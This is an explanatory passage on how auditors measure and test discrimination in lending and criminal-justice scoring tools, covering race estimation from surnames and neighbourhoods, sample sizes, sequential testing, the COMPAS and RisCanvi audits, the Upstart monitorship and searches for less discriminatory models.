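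Suppose 50 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45 percent are white and 5 percent belong to other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 of every 100,000 white Americans and 2 of every 100,000 people in other groups. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

| Group | Share with the surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimated probability |
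|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 6 | 3.00 | 85% |
| White | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |

If she lived in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 white Americans, the same surname would give a 21 percent chance that she is Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, and that loan applicants resemble the general population.

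The auditor can assign each applicant their most likely race, or count someone with an 85 percent chance of being Black as 0.85 toward the totals for Black applicants. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in 2019 that either method can overstate or understate the disparity, depending on how approval is related to race and to the characteristics used to estimate race.

Suppose surnames carry no information about race and a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. It approves 40 percent of applicants in the first, which is 80 percent Black and 20 percent white, and 70 percent in the second, which is 20 percent Black and 80 percent white. The auditor knows only these figures. They are consistent with race making no difference within a neighbourhood, but also with the lender approving Black applicants 25 percentage points less often than their white neighbours.

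| | No gap between neighbours | 25-point gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 46% | 38% |
| White applicants approved | 64% | 72% |
| True gap | 18 points | 34 points |
| Gap if the auditor classifies each person | 30 points | 30 points |
| Gap if the auditor weights by probability | 18 points | 18 points |

Classification overstates the gap in the first world because it counts everyone from the poorly served neighbourhood as Black and leaves out the Black applicants from the other neighbourhood, who do better. Weighting measures the gap exactly in the first world but misses almost half of it in the second, because it assigns Black and white neighbours the same approval rate. Weighting therefore fails in the case that an audit for discrimination most needs to catch. The data are identical in both worlds, so the auditor could not work out which one is real by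 adding more applicants of the same kind.

Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou developed methods for calculating every disparity consistent with the available data. In this example, the gap could be anything from 70 percentage points in favour of white applicants to 10 points in favour of Black applicants. At one extreme, the lender approved every white applicant in the first neighbourhood and no Black applicants in the second, so that 90 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants got loans. At the other, it approved 50 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants.

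A defensible assumption can narrow this range. If the gap between neighbours is the same in both places, each point of that gap adds 0.64 points to the overall gap of 18. An auditor with evidence that the gap between neighbours lies between 0 and 10 points can report an overall gap of between 18 and 24 points. The evidence might come from a survey in which a sample of applicants state their race, or from the lender's mortgages, for which it must record race. Mortgage applicants may differ from people who want a car loan or a credit card, so the auditor should state the assumption alongside the range.

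## What can be verified with limited access

An auditor may have reliable data on outcomes and race but be unable to see how the tool works. The information the auditor does have then determines what the audit can establish.

| What the auditor holds | Can confirm | Can only refute | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores and outcomes | The size of a gap in error rates among the people scored | The owner's account of the formula | Which input causes the gap |
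| The right to submit test cases | That changing a certain fact changes a certain result | That a fact never matters | Whether predictions come true |
| The model itself | Which inputs it uses and, in a simple formula, how each one affects every possible score | In a complex model, that a fact never matters | Why the developers built it that way |
| Training data and design records | Which outcome the developers chose to predict and which variables they dropped | That nobody thought about race | How staff use the scores |

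Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to submit test cases to the system. Training data or a description of the design is weaker evidence, because developers can build very different models from the same data and design, while the answer to a test case comes from the system itself. They compare submitting test cases to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than this access. Cen and Alur acknowledge that test cases can't reveal what the developers intended.

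The people in test files are invented, so an auditor can't check whether they went on to reoffend or default. Measuring a risk assessment tool's error rates therefore also requires records of real people. ProPublica had such records for COMPAS but could not submit test cases.

### How many people an audit needs

Take a tool that flags 20 percent of the Blues who stay out of trouble and 25 percent of the Greens who do. An auditor tests for a gap at the 5 percent level, so the test would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if the two rates were equal. The auditor also wants 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the real gap. Each group must then contain this many people who stayed out of trouble:

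(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle part of the formula measures how much the two rates vary by chance. If police rearrest 30 percent of Greens, the auditor needs about 1,560 released Greens to find 1,090 who were not rearrested. Detecting the same gap in false negative rates takes 1,090 Greens who were rearrested, and so more than 3,600 released Greens in all. Halving the gap to 2.5 points roughly quadruples these sample sizes.

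With only 200 such people in each group, the test would miss the five-point gap almost four times in five. If the observed rates were 20 and 25 percent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in the Greens' favour to 13 points against them. The auditor's finding would then depend on who has the burden of proof. The county would pass if it were presumed compliant until someone proved otherwise, but it would fail if it had to prove that the gap was below 10 points.

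Cen and Alur compare this starting assumption to a legal presumption. They point out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools require enough data to be "statistically significant" but leave key parts of that requirement undefined. If the rules presume compliance, a small agency can pass because it has too little data to show a violation.

### Checking more than once

Tools stay in use after an audit, so an auditor might repeat the test every month on new cases. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and over 12 months the chance of at least one is 46 percent. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. A simplified version works like this:

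1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and takes records in pairs, one Green and one Blue, both of whom stayed out of trouble.
2. Before looking at a pair, she bets a fifth of her money that the tool flagged the Green and not the Blue.
3. If she is right, her money grows by 20 percent. If the tool flagged only the Blue, it shrinks by 20 percent. If the tool treated both alike, nothing changes.
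4. If her money ever reaches $20, she reports a gap.

When the two false positive rates are equal, the bets favour neither side, and the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every pair and stop whenever she likes. With the invented county's rates of 37 and 15 percent, she would reach $20 after about 85 pairs on average. The full method adjusts the bet after each pair, as the results begin to show which group fares worse. It can also allow for a small gap by lowering the payoffs so that only a larger gap is profitable.

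Chugg and colleagues tried the method on credit default data in which a model's results differed by about 3 points between groups. It generally detected the gap sooner than repeated conventional tests corrected for repetition. Uncorrected tests were occasionally faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to many streams of data at once, which could suit a bank with many branches.

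Betting doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. A lender can monitor approval rates daily, but it may take two years to learn which borrowers default. And if the auditor's money never reaches $20, she has not shown that the rates are equal.

### Reconstructing COMPAS

Auditors who have a tool's scores but not its formula can try to infer how it weighs different facts about a person. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained two transparent models on the same facts about the same people, one to predict the tool's score and the other to predict the real outcome. If a fact raises the predicted risk more in the first model than in the second, the tool may be giving that fact too much weight.

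The imitation method was first tested on scores whose workings were partly known. For a simple score that predicts whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon, the imitation recovered the three weights of 3, 1 and 1. For a Chicago police score, the imitation gave no importance to eight facts, including race and sex, that the police said they didn't use.

In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the number of prior offences affected risk similarly in both models. But the model imitating COMPAS added more risk for Black defendants, and less for white ones, than their reoffending justified. It also overstated women's risk. Tan and colleagues then tested whether the data lacked information that COMPAS uses. If that information also helps predict reoffending, both models should make their largest errors about the same people. They did, so the apparent effect of race may partly come from missing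 information, such as a defendant's answers about work or drugs.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticised the imitation approach for this reason and tried to isolate one part of the formula. Northpointe's user guide describes the score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower it. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors, and should reflect age alone. The guide's equation implies that each year of age lowers the score by the same amount, but the lowest raw scores for general reoffending fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

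Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age effect and tested whether a defendant's race helped to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also rejected ProPublica's regression, saying that it assumed a linear effect of age, although the reporters had used three broad age bands.

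I would not read this as clearing COMPAS of racial bias, and a careful auditor wouldn't either.

Their data contained none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. Criminal history also reflects how police treat different groups, so holding it constant can hide a racial difference. Rudin and colleagues cite a more cautious approach by Fisher and co-authors, who searched all the models that closely imitate COMPAS for those that rely most and least on race.

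Northpointe replied that the guide's equation was an "informal description" for practitioners, and that COMPAS counts arrests, not the charges that the researchers had used. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took the first point as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal record and score. Their outside analysis cast serious doubt on the published account of the formula but could not establish the actual formula.

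### Paired test applications

An auditor who can submit test cases can run a paired test, submitting two applications that differ in one respect and comparing the results. The auditor then doesn't have to separate the effects of facts that occur together in real records.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes two early tests in which researchers changed the applicant's stated race in mortgage files given to language models. Bowen and co-authors varied race and credit score in 1,000 real records to create 6,000 applications, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. Cook and Kazinnik used simulated applicants who were identical except for race, and found larger gaps than those in historical lending.

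Changing only the race on a file tests for disparate treatment but misses proxies for race. The lender described earlier, which never sees race but deducts points for certain postcodes, passes this test because its decisions stay the same whatever race the auditor writes on the file. Changing the postcode to one of these might lower the approval rate by 10 percentage points. If 80 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants live in the marked postcodes, this produces an approval gap of 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 percentage points between the groups. A paired test can measure the 10-point drop, but the auditor needs data on real applicants to find the share of each group living in those postcodes.

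Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the neighbourhood:

1. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations in five states.
2. They matched each area with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.
3. They copied each application and changed only the area's relative income and its minority share.
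4. They asked four small language models to approve or deny both versions and to choose reasons from lenders' standard list of nine.
5. They counted the pairs in which the two decisions differed, and tested whether more of the denials fell on the minority-area version than chance would explain.

As an example of the last step, suppose a model treats 900 of 1,000 pairs alike. In 70 of the other 100 pairs, it denies only the minority-area version, and in 30 it denies only the white-area version. If neither version were at a disadvantage, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. A 50–50 split would leave no gap in denial rates, but the neighbourhood would still have changed 100 decisions.

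The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, across 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

Mistral would have come close to passing a test of its decisions alone, with small but statistically significant gaps in 2 of the 15 combinations. Its reasons differed much more. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can do little with, for 51 percent of the minority-area versions and 8 percent of the white-area ones. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas in 7 of the 15 combinations, although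 the files contained no credit history.

The neighbourhood clearly shifted the decisions of three models and the reasons given by all four, which refutes any claim that it makes no difference to these models. The results don't show how any actual lender behaves, however. The files lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. They also stated the area's minority share outright, a much more direct cue than a postcode. The researchers did not use the models' own prompt formats, and nobody reviewed the decisions, as a loan officer might.

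### Inside the model and its records

Test cases can rarely prove that a fact never affects a tool's score. A tool with 43 yes-or-no inputs has almost 9 trillion possible combinations, far more than anyone could test. If the tool is a weighted sum, an auditor with the formula can find out by reading the 43 weights. Anyone can confirm from the PSA's formula that it has no input for race and that a pending charge never lowers a score.

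Reading a language model's weights doesn't give such direct answers, but access to its internal workings can still reveal things that its decisions don't. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined both, using 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names common among Black or white Americans. The outputs looked fair but the internal workings did not, and an auditor limited to submitting test cases would have seen only the outputs.

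Design records can show how developers built and tested a tool. Massachusetts needed Earnest's internal documents to allege that the company's staff had set weights by hand and never tested for disparate impact, since no number of test applications could have revealed that. Records can also disprove a claim that developers never considered race, but records that don't mention race don't prove the claim, because people don't write everything down.

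### Secrecy in court

Vendors often refuse access, saying that their formula is a trade secret. The leading American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to eluding an officer while driving a car that had been used in a shooting. The judge considered a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the formula's secrecy violated his right to due process because it prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

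Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questions and answers on his report, and that he and the judge had seen the same copy (quoted in Winters, *Layered Opacity*). But the court required reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that the company keeps the weights secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Giving both sides the same report is a weak safeguard if neither can learn from it how the score works. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, quoted by Rudin and colleagues, points out that the judge is supposed to decide how much weight the score deserves but understands it no better than the defence does. Checking the answers on the form may not be enough either. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner denied parole, found an error in his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because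 he could not show that the error had affected his score.

Such errors may be common. If staff entered 1 percent of answers wrongly, about three in four of COMPAS's 137-item questionnaires would contain a mistake. Many of those mistakes wouldn't matter to the risk score, because most of the items record a person's needs and aren't used to calculate it, as equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains. The violence score uses no more than 26 items, so at most about 23 percent of questionnaires would contain a mistake that could affect it. A defendant who doesn't know the formula can't tell whether a mistake he has found affected his score.

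The EU's Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about a phone contract that cost about €10 a month. The credit information company had refused to explain its assessment fully, citing trade secrets. The court held that such a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically rule out access when a trade secret is involved.

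This procedure lets an official examine information that is claimed to be secret, a review Loomis never obtained. But it concerns the explanation owed to one applicant, so it would not give an auditor the thousands of scores and outcomes needed to compare error rates between groups.

### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography may allow an owner to prove something about a model without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the owner first publishes a commitment, a digital seal that fixes the model without disclosing it, and then proves that the sealed model has a certain fairness score. Customers could later check that their own decisions came from the same model, but *FairZK* leaves that step to other methods.

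The fairness score is an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average predictions. The calculation uses the model's weights and two statistics about each input: the difference between the groups' averages, and the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. For a logistic regression, a common type of scoring model, with one input and a positive weight, the limit is:

0.25 × weight × difference in averages + 0.5 × weight × furthest distance

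Suppose the weight is 2, the averages differ by 0.1 and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The limit is 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. The owner has proved that the gap is at most 55 percentage points, although the real gap might be about 5. Zhang and colleagues report that their limits correlate closely with measured fairness, so the score may help people compare models. In this example, however, a lender could not use it to prove that the gap is within a tolerance of a few points.

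Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. An earlier method took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that another method would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for one with 62,000. *OATH* (2024) instead checks a sample of the answers that customers have already received, which ties the proof more closely to the model's actual use. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that proofs about group statistics give weaker limits than proofs about how a model treats an individual file, but one method of the latter kind becomes exponentially slower as the network grows.

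All these proofs depend on the data they use. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the group statistics from the census, but a lender's applicants may differ from the general population. They also allow a third party to supply the statistics from a private data set, with a separate proof that the calculation was correct. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), on a related kind of certificate, assumes that the owner cannot choose or alter the data, which it describes as a standard assumption in work on proofs of training. Someone still has to vouch for the data, and a proof cannot make arrest records an accurate measure of crime.

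The main FairZK proof concerns whether average predictions are equal across groups, which is close to demographic parity. It does not establish calibration, so a county that had promised calibrated scores could publish a valid proof and still break its promise.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audited institution can make its system look better than it is, so it matters who picks the auditor and the tests. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the institution hires, from third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. A hired auditor works under a contract that sets the scope of the audit.

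Chicago's experience suggests that an audit's scope can matter as much as who pays for it. The city's police spent more than $3.8 million over ten years on models that ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. The research organisation RAND worked with the department and still concluded that the models were not effective. But in January 2020 the city's inspector general, who had a wider remit, reported that neither RAND nor the police had evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the models, according to Winters.

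Partnership on AI's *Requirement 10* calls for each jurisdiction to publish regular independent reviews of its criminal justice tools, overseen by an outside body. That body would include statisticians, judges, prosecutors, public defenders, civil rights groups, and people who are or have been in prison. The public could comment on both the methods and the results. Legislatures would have to fund the reviews and the data collection when they mandate or buy a tool, which would make it harder for an agency to cut off an auditor whose findings it disliked.

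Even well-funded auditors can do little without records. When some of the partnership's members tried to assess California's pretrial legislation, they could not find adequate data on who was in jail awaiting trial, or any study of how the cut-offs for low, medium and high risk would change the number of people held. Contracts can also limit access to records. Winters describes agencies that accept restrictive terms from vendors and then withhold as many records as state law allows. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can make the purchase conditional on the right to submit test cases, inspect the formula, store scores together with outcomes, and let an auditor publish the results.

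## Searching for a less discriminatory model

An auditor who can use an institution's training data can build other models and check whether any of them would have served the institution as well with a smaller disparity between groups. If so, the disparity was avoidable.

Less discriminatory models often exist because nobody can predict perfectly who will default or reoffend. Two models can each be right about 81 percent of people but wrong about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several people give believable but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

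Suppose a lender has 500 Black and 500 white applicants, 150 of whom would default, and plans to refuse 200. One model relies mostly on the age of an applicant's oldest account, and another relies on card balances.

| | Account-age model | Card-balance model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 | 200 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct predictions | 810 of 1,000 | 810 of 1,000 |
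| Black applicants approved | 370 of 500 | 395 of 500 |
| White applicants approved | 430 of 500 | 405 of 500 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The lender would approve 70 defaulters with either model, so it could not justify the first model's larger gap as necessary for accurate prediction. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. In their view, a firm can hardly call its model necessary if it could have found such an alternative with reasonable effort. The firm would therefore have to search for one, although the person suing normally has to produce the alternative at the third step of a disparate impact claim.

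A very accurate model has fewer equally accurate alternatives. A perfect model has none, and if one group defaults more often, it will approve a smaller share of that group. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible for given group sizes and base rates, and found that models with lower disparity exist in most reasonable settings.

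### The search step by step

Let L(h) be the share of people about whom a model h is wrong. The search then has five steps:

1. Choose the outcome label and the measures of error and disparity, and set the newest records aside.
2. Train the most accurate model, h*, on the older records and note its error, L(h*).
3. Fix a tolerance ε, the additional error that the institution will accept.
4. Among all models with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε, find the one with the smallest disparity.
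5. Compare that model with the existing one on the records set aside.

If the institution sets ε only after it has seen the candidates, it can reject any model it dislikes as slightly too inaccurate.

An auditor can't do the fourth step by trying every model, because a points table for RisCanvi's 43 factors, with 13 permitted values for each weight, has about 10^48 versions. Laufer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. They argue that this rarely matters in practice, because an auditor only needs to find a better model, not the best one.

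### The RisCanvi search

Singh and Castillo ran such a search for RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. They first had to establish who had reoffended, which was hard because a person who returns to prison may be serving time for a crime that predates the earlier release. Staff used to check this by hand. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program and corrected it until its results matched those of researchers at the Catalan Justice Department. The program gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's developers had used.

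They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024. The training data included everyone released from 2010 to 2014, but only the reoffenders among those released from 2015 to 2018. It excluded the others because nobody could yet have known in 2019 which of them would go five years without reoffending.

A solver first searched for the points table with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders a model flags and the share of non-reoffenders it leaves unflagged. Among tables within one percentage point of that result, it then searched for the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Runs from ten starting points produced 78 models. Singh and Castillo combined them by giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, so their rule flags a prisoner only if all 78 models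 do.

The table shows the results for people released in 2019. CatBoost is a more complex machine learning method.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Points table before the search | 78 tables, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
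| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The new rule did not improve overall accuracy. RisCanvi classifies 71.5 percent of people correctly, mainly because it flags so few and about 71 percent of people don't reoffend. Among the 1,881 people in the test, the new rule would flag nearly 300 more people who reoffended and about 300 more who did not. The change helps only if officials think missing a reoffender is worse than flagging someone who would not reoffend.

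The new rule harms prisoners who would not have reoffended, because a high score can count against parole or more open conditions. It makes the groups more equal by raising the false positive rate for all of them. Under RisCanvi, the overall rate was 5.2 percent and the largest gap between groups was 7.5 points, so no group's rate can have been above 12.7 percent. Under the new rule, every group's rate would be at least 27.3 percent.

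Singh and Castillo defend the lowest-score rule with the legal principle that doubts should be resolved in the defendant's favour. The rule wrongly flags far fewer people than the other new models, but more than five times as many as the tool that Catalan prisons use.

The half-point gap may not last either. Women account for less than 4 percent of releases, so the 2019 test probably included only about 70 women, perhaps 40 or 50 of whom did not reoffend. One more false positive would move women's false positive rate by at least 2 points. Among the non-reoffenders in the training data, the gap under the new rule was 14.2 points, compared with 4.9 for RisCanvi. Before promising prisoners equal error rates, the Justice Department should check whether the small gap recurs among people released in later years.

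### Earlier audits of RisCanvi

Two earlier audits had very different access. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), also known as *Informe Tiresias*, used the source code, the inputs and outputs, and a file on people released in 2015. The company rebuilt all ten of RisCanvi's formulas, a short screening version and a full 43-factor version for each of five risks.

Because Dribia had access to the code, it found faults that no outsider could have seen. The screening formula's documentation gave a cut-off of 3.20 for the risk that a prisoner would break the terms of a sentence, but the code used 0.97. The formula rated none of the people who later broke their terms as high-risk. The software itself had no documentation, so any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

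Dribia's bias test accepted error rates for women, foreigners and people under 30 that were between 0.8 and 1.2 times the comparison group's. Dribia reported no serious bias in the full version, but more errors for foreigners when the screening version predicted reoffending. Singh and Castillo's figures for 2019 look worse. False positive rates differed by 7.5 percentage points between groups and averaged 5.2 percent, so one group's rate was at least 2.4 times another's, which would fail Dribia's criterion. The studies covered people released in different years, which may explain part of the difference.

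Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi with a model such as CatBoost or, failing that, reviewing the cut-offs. Singh and Castillo's results weaken the case for CatBoost, because a points table that staff could add up by hand had almost the same balanced accuracy and a much smaller gap in false positive rates. Dribia measured an AUC of 0.65 for general reoffending, which gives a rough idea of what new cut-offs could achieve. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders both follow bell curves, a tool with that AUC misses about 52 percent of reoffenders when it wrongly flags 27.8 percent of non-reoffenders. By this estimate, moving RisCanvi's cut-off would account for more than half of the fall in the false negative rate from 84.3 to 31.1 percent, and better weights would account for the rest.

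Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* describes an audit of RisCanvi by a non-profit that did not have the code or individual files. The auditors interviewed prisoners and people who work inside and outside the prison system, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with the tool's risk factors. They concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair, and that its factors were related to risk in arbitrary ways. The summary gives no error rates for any group, so it offers little support for the fairness claim. The interviews are more informative, because they revealed problems that Dribia could not have learned about from the code. Prisoners often did not know their risk level or had no lawyer to help them contest it, and some of the lawyers and psychologists who work with RisCanvi did not fully understand it.

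### The Upstart monitorship

Few lenders have let outsiders search for alternatives to their models and publish the results. Upstart, an online lending platform, did so after a dispute over its use of data about borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center warned that using this data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. The two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also made an adjustment for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same racial group.

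In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor looked for less discriminatory alternatives if a group's adverse impact ratio for approvals fell below 0.90, or if its average interest rate was higher than the comparison group's by more than 0.30 standard deviations. Only the approval ratio for Black applicants crossed its threshold. The public version of the report omits that ratio.

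The monitor searched for alternatives by removing different combinations of inputs and varying the training settings, and two candidates stood out. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own error measure, which has a confidential formula and covers both default and early repayment.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
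| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were correct, so every disagreement counts as the alternative's mistake. When the monitor compared the models only on how well they predicted default, Model 2 did as well as the existing model. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely to default. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked it to apply the same method to later versions.

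### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on ε, the amount by which an alternative model's error could exceed the current model's. To estimate a model's error, Upstart splits its past loans into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. The results vary, and the monitor calculated that an average over five parts would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68 percent of the time. It accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher, reasoning that Upstart already tolerated that much uncertainty.

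Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts. Suppose the existing model's errors are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each part. The alternative's average of 505 is well within the existing model's normal variation, so it passes the monitor's test. But it does worse on every part, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists, but it can't show whether 5 points matter to the business. The monitor's rule addresses that question with an allowance that depends on how noisy the estimate is. With 15 results instead of five, the allowance shrinks from 10 points to about 5, although neither model has changed. A lender with less data would therefore have to give up more accuracy.

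It would make more sense to base the tolerance on losses the lender accepts elsewhere. Upstart, for example, usually replaces its model only if the new one is at least 1 point better, so it already treats smaller differences as unimportant. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders allow a 5 percent drop in a standard measure of how well scores separate defaulters from others. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that lenders commonly consider alternatives whose accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the existing model's, or that still outperform an earlier version of it.

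The monitor also tested whether a measured loss in performance would persist. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests small differences in development can disappear in use. However, the monitor had used later loans, including those from 2019, to decide which inputs to remove, which may have helped the less discriminatory model.

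Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that the dispute was still unresolved when the work ended. Upstart had adopted the 0.90 trigger and most of the other recommendations, but not the tolerance. It argued that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative, because its developers built the existing model to be as accurate as possible. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

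### Gains that vanish on new data

A search can also find improvements that are only due to chance. Suppose an auditor tries 100 models that all have a true gap of 5 points, and chance typically moves each measured gap by 2 points. If these chance errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about zero. On new applicants, that model's gap will be about 5 points.

Laufer and colleagues show that a model can look accurate and fair on existing data and still be useless to a lender. For example, a rule could approve exactly those past applicants who repaid, along with every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the recent data, but no lender could use it. Developers normally guard against such rules by testing a model on records they didn't use to build it. In a lawsuit, though, both sides may already have seen all the records,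 and the outcomes of recent loans may not be known for years. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory alternative. A court also has to ask whether the proposed model is reasonable, partly by checking that it isn't much more complex than the original.

That leaves judges a lot of discretion. A regulator could reduce the problem by having a neutral party set aside a random sample of records for testing before anyone starts searching. Reductions in disparity can hold up in such a test. When Laufer and colleagues generated alternative models at random, some had smaller disparities on new data, in some cases with no loss of accuracy.

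### Using race to choose the model

Measuring a racial disparity requires knowing or estimating each applicant's race. The final model need not use race as an input, but the lender has chosen it partly for its effect on racial groups. Critics can argue that this choice is itself disparate treatment.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, can be cited by both sides. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

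A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model before scoring anyone resembles an employer designing an exam. The lender is in a weaker position if it reverses past decisions because of their racial pattern. Since the 2026 credit rule, it would also have more difficulty arguing that it was trying to avoid a disparate impact claim under the federal credit statute.

### Arbitrary results for individuals

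When the invented lender switches from the account-age model to the card-balance model, it approves 25 more Black applicants and 25 fewer white ones. A white applicant who loses a loan because of the switch can complain that an equally accurate model would have approved him. Some Black applicants had the same complaint before the switch, and neither model is more correct than the other.

Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens with RisCanvi's possible replacements. Two of the 78 models, picked at random, gave a randomly chosen prisoner the same prediction 91 percent of the time. By their formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35 percent of people could agree as little as 54 percent of the time if the errors were spread as evenly as possible. In practice, the models mostly made their errors about the same people, even though their weights differed considerably, so agreement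 between them doesn't mean that a prediction is right.

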